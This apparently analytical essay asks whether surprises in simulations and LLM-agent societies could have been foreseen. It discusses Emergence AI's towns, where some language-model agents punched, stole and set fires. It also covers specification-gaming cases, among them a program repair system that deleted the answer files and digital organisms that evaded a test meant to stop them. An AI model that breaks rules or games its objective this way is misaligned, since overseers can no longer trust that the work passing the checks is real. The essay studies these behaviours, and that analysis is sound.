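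A careful reader of the prompts could have predicted that agents in some town would fight, but not which town. Agents had a need called influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to replenish it, before adding that physical violence was criminal. The role description for Anchor, the conflict mediator, instructed it to manufacture productive conflict and described complacency as the enemy. In the Grok town, another agent punched Anchor within hours of the start. Anchor hit back with the message "punch the complacency out!", which fit its instructions. The Claude agents had the same prompts and never threw a punch.

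Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* says the researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. This might explain the Gemini town, where crime built up over two weeks, but it does not fit the Grok town, where five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and published the figures from one representative run. The numbers varied between runs, but the company found the general character of each town consistent. If so, the best forecast for another Grok town with the same set-up is that it will collapse. The same reasoning lets an experimenter predict how often random Life patterns will produce gliders. How confident the forecast should be depends on how many runs "several" means. If something has happened in all of n trials,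 Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. Three collapses in three runs would therefore justify 80% confidence, and ten in ten would justify 92%.

Before the towns appeared, Li and Tao (2026) made two relevant criticisms of such simulations in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. First, researchers often present a few selected transcripts and seldom measure how much the results vary between runs, which makes instability easy to overlook. Second, the rules of interaction, the order in which agents act and the information they start with can matter more than the agents themselves. Emergence AI changed only the models, so its results don't show whether the Grok town would have survived if agents had gained no influence by punching. Li and Tao also object that such agents are poor stand-ins for people,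 but this matters less here because the company wanted to study the agents themselves.

Akkil and colleagues accept much of this. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and note that they chose cheaper models over each company's best. They are more optimistic about early warning. The towns' crime counts separated within the first week, and they write that the outcomes were "essentially fixed by then". But two of the five towns had died out by the end of that week, so there was nothing left to forecast for them. Early differences between runs are also easy to find once the outcomes are known. A fairer test would be to identify warning signs in some runs and use them to predict others, which the company could do with its repeat runs.

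The mixed town also tests forecasts that assume a model will behave among other models as it does among copies of itself. In the Grok town, 4.6% of actions were violations. At that rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions, but they committed only ten. Gemini's rate fell much less, from 5.3% to 4.2%. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations and the third committed three, so Gemini's average rate was a poor guide to any one agent's behaviour.

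The researchers think the Grok agents behaved better in the mixed town because most of their neighbours broke few rules. The agents' roles may also have contributed, since Grok filled all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. In an interview for Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil said that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads the same way. Forecasting a town's behaviour would require knowing how strongly agents respond to what the others do, which is hard to estimate when they have 120 tools but much easier in a game with only a few choices.

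### Conventions and tipping points

In a naming game, a program repeatedly pairs agents at random. Each partner chooses a name for the same thing, and both do better if the names match. No agent sees the whole population, but a shared name can still spread, because agents that have matched on a name have a reason to use it again.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied conventions of this kind among language-model agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) summarises the main findings of this line of work: populations settle on conventions, they can develop biases that no individual agent has, and a minority that never changes its choice can overturn an established convention. Opinion models had already predicted the last of these, and experiments with people had confirmed it.

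The collective biases are harder to derive from a simple model. If ten names are interchangeable and no agent prefers any of them, each name should win in about a tenth of populations. A bias can still arise if agents respond differently to their experiences with different names. Suppose agents with no history choose A and B equally often. After a failed match, those that chose A try it again 60% of the time, while those that chose B try it again 50% of the time. An experimenter who tested the agents before their first interaction would find no preference, yet A would win more often than B.

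A small model shows where tipping points come from. Suppose each agent remembers the last five choices it encountered and follows the majority. If a fraction φ of all choices are B, the probability that at least three of the five are B is

10φ³(1 − φ)² + 5φ⁴(1 − φ) + φ⁵.

When 30% of choices are B, this gives 16%, and on the next pass 3%, so B dies out. When 70% are B, A dies out instead. The population therefore has two stable states. If 10% of agents always choose B, the others still choose it only about 1% of the time. But once these fixed agents exceed about 16.5% of the population, the state in which most agents choose A is no longer stable, and everyone ends up choosing B. If the fixed agents then leave, the others continue to choose B.

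Majority rule is an assumption about how agents respond. In *Conformity generates collective misalignment in AI agents societies*, De Marzo and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a response law to populations of language-model agents. As Magistrali and Shani describe it, the law predicts whether a population can stay for a long time in a state it will eventually leave, what fraction of fixed agents is enough to tip it, and whether the change persists after those agents are gone. Older opinion models address the same questions, but their answers depend on the response the modeller assumed rather than one measured from the agents. The fitted law may still match the runs it was estimated from better than new ones, so forecasts made before a run are a stricter test.

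### Sealed forecasts for twelve agents

Magistrali and Shani made such forecasts. They recorded each prediction and its scoring rule in their project archive before the relevant runs, but do not claim to have registered them outside the project.

Each population has 12 agents that run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. The agents repeatedly judge the same computer-security alert, and each either keeps it open for human review or closes it as harmless. In every round, the program draws 12 random pairs. Both partners choose before seeing each other's choice, then each adds the interaction to a memory that holds its last five interactions. Under the rules in the prompt, an agent earns 100 points for matching its partner and loses 50 for differing.

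All twelve agents choose this way for 15 rounds. The researchers then replace k randomly chosen agents with ones that always close the alert. The forecast is for the average probability that the remaining agents will close it.

It starts from a response curve, g(d), the average probability that an agent closes the alert when d of its five remembered partners did. The researchers estimated the curve from the first 15 rounds of twelve runs, before any fixed agents arrived. They could read the probabilities from the model's output instead of inferring them from the agents' choices.

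The next step is to work out what the agents will remember once k of the N agents are fixed. If the others close the alert with probability m, the probability that a remembered choice is "close" is roughly

φ = ((N − k)m + k)/N.

With N = 12, k = 4 and m = 0.6537, this is (8 × 0.6537 + 4)/12 = 0.769. If the five memories are independent, an agent remembers five closures 27% of the time, four 40% of the time, three 24% of the time, and two or fewer 8% of the time. Weighting g(d) by these chances gives the average response:

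F(m) = Σ C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5,

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the five memories.

The forecast is the value of m for which F(m) = m. Agents that close the alert at this rate give one another memories that lead them to close it at the same rate. This is a mean-field model, which approximates each agent as responding to the population's average rather than to particular neighbours. Applying F repeatedly to an initial guess gives the solution. Near the solution for k = 4, each step reduces the error to about 37% of its previous size, so an error of 0.1 falls to about 0.014 after two steps.

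The response curve also indicates whether to expect a tipping point. In the majority model, an agent's response jumps from 0 to 1 when its number of B memories rises from two to three. In the measured curve, one more remembered closure raises the probability by at most 0.181. If φ rises by a small amount, the probability that each of the five memories is a closure rises by the same amount, so the average response rises by at most 5 × 0.181 ≈ 0.90 times that amount. Because this factor is less than 1, the feedback always shrinks, and the model has only one self-consistent solution. Adding fixed agents can move that solution but can't create a second one.

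When Magistrali and Shani resampled their data, the 95% interval for this number ran from 0.78 to 1.02, so they can't entirely rule out a second stable state. Their recovery tests, however, are consistent with a single stable state. They replaced six fixed agents with ordinary agents after either 5 or 30 rounds. Both times the average returned close to the predicted undisturbed level, whereas under majority rule it would have stayed where it was.

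### How good were the forecasts?

| Fixed agents (k) | Forecast | Measured average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.005 |

Each measured average comes from four runs. The researchers had set themselves the easy standard of coming within 0.05 in at least two of the three cases. As they point out, answering 0.65 every time would also have passed. But the average error would then have been 0.029, about five times the model's 0.006. The model also did better than estimates drawn from the results at k = 1, 3 and 6, the best of which had an average error of 0.016.

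The errors are so small that luck probably helped. With k = 4, the standard deviation between runs was 0.026, so the average of four runs has a standard error of about 0.013. Even a perfect forecast would typically miss such an average by about 0.01. The researchers later ran eight more populations with k = 4 and made the forecast with a slightly corrected formula, which excludes the agent itself from the count of possible partners. The forecast was 0.663 and the result was 0.633.

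That run belonged to a larger test with populations of 12, 24 and 48 agents. All ten forecasts came within 0.05, but all were too high, usually by about 0.03 when fixed agents were present. With two control conditions included, eight of the twelve results fell below the predicted range. An error of about 0.03 is therefore a better guide to the method's accuracy than 0.006. Magistrali and Shani looked for the causes of error in the first three forecasts and found two faults that had partly cancelled each other out. Agents responded differently to a given memory after the fixed agents arrived, and the memories did not follow the assumed distribution.

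An error of 0.03 is still small for a method that takes its response curve entirely from undisturbed populations. The method also worked for populations four times as large as those the curve came from. As predicted, the variance of the population's average fell in inverse proportion to the number of agents, although the fluctuations were larger than predicted.

### Why testing one agent was not enough

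Experimenters can estimate the response with less computation by testing a single agent. Magistrali and Shani gave one agent invented histories, varying how many partners had closed the alert, where those closures came in the sequence, and what the agent had done. They then simulated a population of agents that responded in the same way. For the undisturbed population, this forecast was 0.18 above the true average of about 0.54, a far larger error than that of any forecast based on group behaviour.

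The two methods use the same model and the same kind of memory, but the invented histories don't occur in the proportions that a real population produces. In a real population, an agent that remembers four closures has probably closed the alert several times itself, and its partners' choices partly reflect its own earlier ones. The curve g(d) averages over these connections without identifying them, so it is useful for prediction but doesn't show what would happen if an experimenter changed only one memory.

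Asking an agent for its judgement with no history was even less informative. The researchers compared two alerts about a data transfer to a backup company that differed only in whether an unimportant log entry was missing or had arrived late. A lone agent closed the alert with the missing entry with probability 0.39 and the one with the late entry with probability 0.34. In groups of twelve, the averages were about 0.26 and 0.54, so the gap was much larger and in the opposite direction. The small gap for lone agents nearly vanished when the prompt listed the two options in the other order.

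Single-agent tests did better when the evidence strongly favoured one answer, because groups then stayed close to what a lone agent would choose. The researchers also tried an alert with an explicit rule against closing it while a required record was missing. A lone agent almost never closed it, and the single-agent method correctly predicted that agents in a group would rarely do so even when six others always did. The group-based forecast was just as good, so this case doesn't favour either method. A tester could use lone agents to find the cases where they are undecided, then use the more expensive group runs on those.

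### From two choices to a town

The successful forecasts all concern one small model and one task, with agents that had an explicit reward for agreeing. Agents without that reward might respond to one another much less, or differently. Magistrali and Shani had also seen the results for k = 1, 3 and 6 when they chose to use a response curve, and the three cases they then predicted lie among those. The curve itself used only the rounds before any fixed agents arrived, but their decision to use one drew on what happened afterwards.

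The forecasts also concern an average. They don't predict when nearly all the agents in a particular population will agree for a time, which depends on chance fluctuations that the model underestimates. The curve is based only on agents' choices, not the reasons they give for them. When agents could read one another's reasons, the averages fell below the forecasts and hardly changed with k.

The method can be applied to another model only if its agents' choices vary. The researchers tried models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, but these gave nearly the same answer whatever they remembered, so there was no curve to measure. Their answers might have varied on a different task, so this result doesn't show that they can't be influenced.

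Forecasts based on Emergence AI's Claude town have the same limitation. Its agents never saw a crime, so their record doesn't show how they would respond to one. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent twice burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade. Kade threatened the arsonist and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Nobody could have estimated how likely they were from 15 days of peaceful behaviour among other Claude agents.

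## Which surprises could have been foreseen, and how far can the record be trusted?

Emergence AI counted its agents' actions, so readers can see how rare Kade's two thefts were among 4,122 actions. Most reports of surprise give no such total. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes and received 90, but nobody knows how many experiments the contributors had run. If each anecdote came from a different experiment, 90 would be 30% of 300 experiments but only 0.9% of 10,000. The collection therefore shows that surprises happen in many kinds of simulation, but not how often.

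It is also unclear what to count. Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too many and lose a little fitness. In one run, an organism evolved that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. This is one anecdote however many times the team ran the experiment, so it does not give a rate of surprises. Richard Lenski's team did report a usable rate when they tested whether digital organisms would evolve a complex logical function called EQU. It appeared in about half of their replicate populations.

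Researchers also miss surprises, which makes the count too low. In one study of digital organisms, some populations had evolved genomes about twice as long as the others. The team discovered that organisms had found a way to duplicate their whole genome only after the paper's reviewers noticed the two groups in the data and asked about them. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, found that some simulated populations kept producing a substance that helped their neighbours but harmed the producer, although most populations stopped when the harm was increased. In the populations that continued, the genes for the substance overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so most mutations that stopped production also damaged those essential genes. Frénoy thought this was probably an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes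 exist in nature.

Published papers leave out many of the failures. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers choose rewards for simulated self-driving cars. Correspondence about eight publications showed that the researchers had in every case adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Each discarded reward was a small failed prediction about what the car would learn. Even the final version was often hard to reconstruct, because only one of ten papers thoroughly described its reward, the weight given to future rewards, the length of a time step and the conditions that ended a drive.

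Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. This could supply the missing total, but the answers would still depend on what people remember.

### What knowing the outcome does to memory

The standard experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975 and reappeared in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff gave students 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing how the event had ended. Four other groups read the same account with a sentence added that reported one of the outcomes as fact. The reported outcome was different for each group, so three of the four groups read something false.

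In one version, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, people who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than people who had not been told the outcome. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

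Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Students who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

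The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats than did students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, when researchers explain a simulation after watching it, their explanation may fit the result well but rest on facts that nobody would have picked out beforehand.

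People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. The probabilities they recalled were higher than their original ones for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

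FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people. Seda and colleagues, whose attempt failed in 2025, concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. A 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff is closer to the present subject because it concerned the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of that study, which succeeded with 608 people and found a modest effect. The bias is probably real, but 10 points is not a reliable estimate of its size in researchers who look back on their own simulations.

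Lehman and colleagues know about this problem but worry mainly about readers, who see the explanation together with the result and may decide that the experimenter should have known. They think experimenters themselves are "well-situated to objectively report on their subjective experience of surprise".

Hindsight bias makes people remember having expected what happened, so it should make experimenters report too little surprise. It could explain why a researcher says she expected a result all along, but not why she still says years later that it astonished her. But other factors also shaped these stories. Many of them circulated for years at conferences and in laboratories as entertainment, and a story is more entertaining if the experimenter was completely baffled. The organisers then asked for surprising stories and chose the best ones.

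Some experimenters may also have had no expectation about what later surprised them. Krcah, for example, probably never considered whether a creature might kick up its foot and turn over, so his surprise doesn't show that he had judged it unlikely.

Experimenters' actions before they knew a result are better evidence of what they expected than their later recollections, because hindsight cannot change those actions. Ofria built a test to stop replication rates from rising, so he must have expected it to work. Hodjat's team checked a suspiciously short program on every possible input, which makes little sense unless they thought it would fail. Neither action shows how probable they thought the outcome was.

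Claims of successful prediction need at least as much caution. Researchers can present a finding as if it had been their hypothesis from the start, sometimes without meaning to mislead. Suppose a team looks at 20 relationships in its data, none of them real, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by chance. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the team reports that one and says theory predicted it, readers can't tell this from a real prediction. When Leibo's team wrote that joint hunting increased "as expected", the claim was easy to believe because the reward for joint hunting had gone up. Readers have less reason to accept the phrase when the theory could also have explained the opposite result.

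### Sorting the cases

Anyone who judges today whether an old surprise was foreseeable already knows the outcome. The students in Fischhoff's third experiment were in the same position when they had to guess what people who did not know the ending had thought, and telling themselves to ignore the ending hardly helped. A stricter rule is to count an outcome as foreseeable only if, before the run, somebody could have pointed to a theory, an earlier result or an easy test that indicated it. The table applies this rule to some of the better-documented cases.

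| Case | Kind of outcome | Particular outcome | Timing or threshold | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krcah's jumping creatures | Yes, Sims had already had trouble with falling creatures | Perhaps, by working out the score of a toppling pole | No | No |
| Ofria's test-evading organisms | Yes, the test inputs never changed | No | No | No |
| Tierra's parasites | Partly, since programs could run one another's code | No | No, Ray expected years of work | No |
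| Axelrod's second tournament | Partly: programs that never defected first did well again, but very forgiving ones did not | Yes, tit for tat had won the first tournament | Not applicable | No |
| Tournament about copying | Partly, since copiers get behaviours that others have already selected | No | Not applicable | No |
| Survival of the flattest | Yes, from theory | Yes, at high enough mutation rates | No | No |
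| Hamilton's rule in robots | Yes, from theory | Yes, the direction of change in 21 of 25 combinations | Threshold yes, number of generations no | No |
| Hide-and-seek | Yes, from exploits in earlier simulations | Yes for box surfing, by a one-minute test | No | Not applicable |
| Pricing programs | Disputed | No | No | Not before the first simulations |
| Emergence AI's towns | Yes, violence in some town, from the prompts | No, unless earlier runs were available | No | No |
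| Groups judging a security alert | Yes, more closures with more fixed agents | No, for any one group | No | Yes, the average to within about 0.03 |

Researchers could usually have foreseen, at least in part, what kind of outcome would occur, but almost never when. The one success in the timing column is the threshold in Hamilton's rule, which comes from a formula. The table includes these cases because they were well documented, so the proportion of each answer can't be generalised to other simulations. Some answers are also debatable. For example, a critic could argue that Tierra's parasites were fully foreseeable because biologists know that parasites are common in nature.

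Even a poor forecast of how long evolution will take can prompt experimenters to check for errors. Feldt looked for an error because his aircraft controllers became nearly perfect too soon. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a robot arm to a target in a newly modified simulator. They expected this to take about as long as their earlier experiments, but it took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that the modification had disabled its main motor. The arm was turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that the whole robot swung round. Without a forecast of the timing, they might have accepted the arm's final score and missed the fault.

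### Broad questions and narrow ones

An experimenter's score depends heavily on whether she is predicting the kind of outcome or the particular outcome. Suppose she gives a 90% chance that evolution will exploit some loophole, and a 5% chance to the one it actually exploits. Her Brier score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for the first prediction and (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90 for the second.

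But the 0.90 is misleading if someone chooses the question after seeing the result. Suppose she had listed 20 possible loopholes beforehand and given each a probability of 5%, and exactly one appeared. She would score about 0.90 on that one and 0.0025 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.05. Her probabilities were reasonable, but a person who collects surprises afterwards keeps the question on which she did badly and never hears about the other 19, which makes experimenters look worse at prediction than they are. However, the loophole that appears is often one that nobody would have listed, and then there is no probability to score.

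Broad forecasts are easier to get right, but they may not help anyone design an experiment. If Ofria had been told that his organisms would probably find some way round his test, he would not have known what to change. A forecast that they would come to depend on something constant across the tests would have been more useful, because he could then have checked the inputs. That forecast is more specific than "some loophole" but more general than "organisms that recognise these inputs and stop replicating". Experimenters can often find a question at this level, specific enough to suggest a remedy but general enough to answer in advance.

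### Why some outcomes were easier to foresee

The most familiar explanation for surprises is strong optimisation of a measure. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores.

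If an easy way to score well exists and the search can reach it, a long search will probably find it. This makes it easier to predict that a search will exploit some loophole than to predict which one, though some loopholes are simple enough to find by hand. A tester could have submitted an empty list to the sorting test before running GenProg, but would have been much less likely to think of deleting the files.

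Optimisation can also make a particular outcome more predictable. Waibel's robots started with random networks, and hundreds of generations of selection moved them towards the behaviour that Hamilton's rule predicts. Some surprising simulations optimise nothing. The Game of Life has no score to exploit, yet nobody could predict how the R pentomino would end.

Another explanation is that experimenters do not know their own simulators well enough. This fits box surfing and the vibrating soft robots, and it suggests exploring a simulator before training anything in it. But ordinary exploration may not be enough. Researchers at the University of Freiburg applied an evolutionary algorithm to the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the game keep awarding points. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played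 the game for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

Experts can also be too confident in a model they have checked. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model they had tested thoroughly. His evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Their model had worked for the arrangements physicists normally consider, but the algorithm was not restricted to those. Experimenters can therefore safely predict that almost any simulator has untested cases, but this prediction doesn't help them choose which cases to check.

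Agents that adapt to one another create a different difficulty, because each step changes what will work next. This explains why Axelrod's advice about forgiveness went out of date and why the later stages of hide-and-seek were harder to foresee than the earlier ones. Adaptation is a problem mainly when it can introduce new strategies, and less so when it moves a population towards a balance among strategies the forecaster already knows. The fruit traders, for example, adjusted to one another until they settled on prices that moved in the direction economists expected. The groups that judged a security alert were also predictable, because one could calculate the average at which the agents' influence on one another balanced out.

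Outcomes near a threshold are hard to predict because a small error in the forecast changes the answer. Hamilton's rule does not predict whether altruism will spread or decline exactly at its threshold. The theory behind survival of the flattest correctly predicted that slow organisms would win at high mutation rates, but a forecaster could easily have been wrong about which organisms would win at any rate between 0.88 and 3.66 mutations per genome. But varied results do not always mean that a population is close to a threshold. In Frénoy's experiment, most populations stopped helping their neighbours and a few did not. When the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting populations, the same ones kept helping. Someone who had examined their genes first could have predicted which they would be.

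Theory helped a great deal where it applied, as with Hamilton's rule, but researchers can have a theory and not use it. *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* (Resnick) describes a case from biology. Biologists believed that slime-mould cells gathered into clusters because special "pacemaker" cells signalled to them. In 1970 Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel published a model in which identical cells could gather without any pacemaker, but other researchers continued to assume for about another decade that pacemakers were necessary. Theories can also conflict on a new case, as the two arguments about evolving mutation rates did.

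Earlier replicates are probably the most dependable source of forecasts. Once Lenski's team had seen EQU evolve in about half of its populations, a 50% chance was a sensible forecast for the next one. The team could not have predicted how EQU would evolve, since the organisms that performed it used anything from 17 to 43 instructions, and no two solutions were alike. Replicates are also of little use for forecasting a new set-up. In hide-and-seek, the number of stages changed with the set-up, so a count from one version of the game might not hold in another.

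Several of these explanations are hard to separate, because optimisation, a complicated simulator and mutual adaptation often occur together. Comparing different questions about the same experiment helps. In hide-and-seek, it was foreseeable that the agents would find some kind of exploit, but not when box surfing would appear. The agents, the simulator and the amount of training were the same for both questions, so they can't explain the difference. The breadth of each question can explain it, along with whether somebody had a relevant theory, test or earlier result. Optimisation, simulator complexity and mutual adaptation are more useful for deciding what sort of surprise to look for.

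### Did knowing about earlier loopholes help?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna also keeps a public list of cases, which began with about 30 in 2018 and has grown through submissions from others. The list includes only clear cases of gaming, so, like the anecdotes, it doesn't include the total number of experiments. It is more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating how likely a loophole is.

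Researchers have continued to leave loopholes despite such examples. Krcah knew Sims's work and still rewarded a creature for falling over. More than thirty years after Sims, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found a similar problem in a widely used benchmark for simulated humanoid robots. In the methods it compares, a language model writes a reward function, a program trains a robot on it, and the model revises the reward after seeing the results. The researchers scored the trained robots on the benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling. Nine of the 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the available reward, but two raters judged all nine unnatural, and many flailed wildly.

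This is one of the few cases with a proper count, although a small one. Both raters co-wrote the study, the nine controllers were not independent of one another, and an ugly gait can still count as walking. Two controllers written by hand are stronger evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained ones. Anyone designing the benchmark could therefore have found this flaw before training any controllers, by trying to score well without walking.

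In a separate task, a robot was trained to scratch a patient's itch. It did well on the benchmark's main reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on the benchmark's second reward, which was based on human preferences. The designers had foreseen that completing the task might not be enough, and their second measure showed the problem.

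In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could. 68% of them produced a reward that was tailored too closely to their own algorithm or settings. Most also wrote rewards that did not specify the task correctly. Booth and colleagues trace this to the experts judging how good each situation was separately, while a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

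In an invented example, a designer gives a robot 10 points for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 1 point for every step it spends close to the goal. Each number seems sensible, because arriving is better than being nearby. But a robot with 50 steps left can earn 50 points by waiting next to the goal and only 10 by going straight in. The designer could have predicted this by adding up the points for a few possible behaviours.

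Experts' ideas about what will improve a system are not very reliable either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 changes to the process of writing rewards, some from published methods and some the researchers' own. Presumably somebody expected each change to help, but only four clearly did. Many of the others had effects too small or too variable to measure, so they may help a little, though probably less than the people who proposed them hoped.

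This evidence understates the value of experience, because a loophole that researchers foresee and close produces no surprise to report. Ellefsen's team prevented their agents from inheriting the answers, but the collection mentions this precaution only because the agents found another shortcut. Other teams may have closed every loophole and had nothing to submit. Lehman and colleagues believe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, although these sometimes fail in a new simulation. Checking this would require comparing experienced and inexperienced designers on the same task and counting the loopholes in each group's first attempts.

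### How people reason about populations without a leader

Studies of students come closer to such a comparison, and some of these studies recorded predictions before the simulation ran. In the 1990s, Resnick had about a dozen high-school students work with StarLogo, a programming language for simulating thousands of simple creatures at once. Two of the students, whom he calls Ari and Fadhil, simulated cars on a one-lane road. A car slowed down if another was close ahead or if it detected a police radar trap, and otherwise sped up to the speed limit.

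Ari and Fadhil correctly predicted a jam behind the trap. Resnick then asked what would happen if only some cars had radar detectors. Ari thought that only those cars would slow down, but Fadhil realised that they would hold up the cars behind them. With detectors in a quarter of the cars, the traffic looked the same as before. Finally, Resnick asked about a road with no trap. Fadhil and the other students who saw the program expected the cars to spread out evenly, but jams formed. The cars had started at random distances from one another, so some had to brake immediately, which made the cars behind them brake too. When the students spaced the cars evenly and started them all at the same speed, the jams disappeared.

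Resnick concludes that people tend to assume a pattern must have a leader or an outside cause, such as an accident on the road. His evidence is suggestive, but the group was small, and he showed the traffic program to the other students after it had already surprised the first two. A program chosen for that reason is likely to surprise more people than an average one. Levy and Wilensky cite several studies in which people misunderstood emergent phenomena, and ask whether untrained people also have some strengths. Fadhil's answer about the radar detectors is a good example of one, because he predicted the behaviour of the whole line by following the effect from one car to the next.

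Experts make similar mistakes. Resnick and another student, Callie, programmed simulated termites to gather wood chips. A termite picked up a chip when it bumped into one, and put it down when it bumped into another chip. Both doubted this would work, since termites would take chips from piles as well as add to them. They tried it with 1,000 termites and 2,000 scattered chips. After 20,000 steps there were 34 piles, with an average of 44 chips each.

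The explanation is simple enough that Resnick could have found it before running the program. Termites put chips down only next to other chips, so they can't start a new pile or restore one that has lost its last chip. This means the number of piles can fall but never rise. Resnick writes that this suddenly seemed obvious as he and Callie watched, but hindsight bias can produce the same feeling. The direction of the change can be predicted from this argument without a simulation, but its speed and the figure of 34 piles cannot.

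Training does seem to change how people think about such systems. In *Complex Systems and Education*, Jacobson summarises his 1999 comparison of undergraduates with scientists who studied complex systems. He asked both groups about problems such as how ants find food and how to design a city. The students tended to assume central control and a single cause, and one proposed a city with centralised housing and food distribution. The scientists more often described many causes, chance and local interactions. But Jacobson compared how people explained things and did not check whether their predictions came true, so the scientists may be no better than the students at predicting, for example, where a city's traffic will jam.

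## How accurate are experts and AI systems when asked before an experiment?

Jacobson compared how students and scientists explained complex systems, but not how well they could predict them. Social scientists have tested prediction directly by asking people to forecast an experiment's results and then scoring the forecasts. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 treatments in an experiment on effort. All participants did the same task, and the treatments varied their pay per unit of work or added a psychological motive.

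The experts' average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Part of this is arithmetic. If n people make forecasts f₁ to fₙ of a result t, and f̄ is their average, then

mean of (fᵢ − t)² = (f̄ − t)² + mean of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree. It can't be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. But the average forecast can still be less accurate than most of the individual ones. Suppose a treatment raises output by 10%. Forecasts of 4%, 9% and 17% fall on both sides of the true value, so their errors cancel and the average is exactly 10%. Forecasts of 14%, 19% and 27% are all too high, and averaging doesn't remove an error they share. Their average is 20%, which is closer to the true value than only the 27%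 forecast.

Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or more experience with the setting were no more accurate than other experts, and their field made no difference. As a group, experts predicted the results more accurately than nonexperts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments.

Someone choosing among many ideas needs forecasts that rank them in the right order. *Megastudies* describes an exercise trial, published in 2021, in which 30 scientists in small teams designed 54 ways of encouraging people to work out and tested them all on 61,293 participants. If most of the 54 treatments have similar effects, even forecasts with very small errors will put many of them in the wrong order.

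Forecasters may do well on a single experiment by chance, so it helps to look at many. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers can post upcoming studies, had collected 76,313 predictions about 150 studies by mid-2026. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed its first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Researchers can correct for a consistent overestimate by shrinking the next forecast, provided that the new study resembles the old ones.

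Academics on the platform were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists had no advantage in their own field. More confident people were less accurate, though DellaVigna and Pope had listed confidence among the predictors of accuracy, so the relationship may vary between groups. Some forecasters did well in study after study, so forecasting skill does exist, but past scores are a better guide to it than job titles.

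### Language models as forecasters of social experiments

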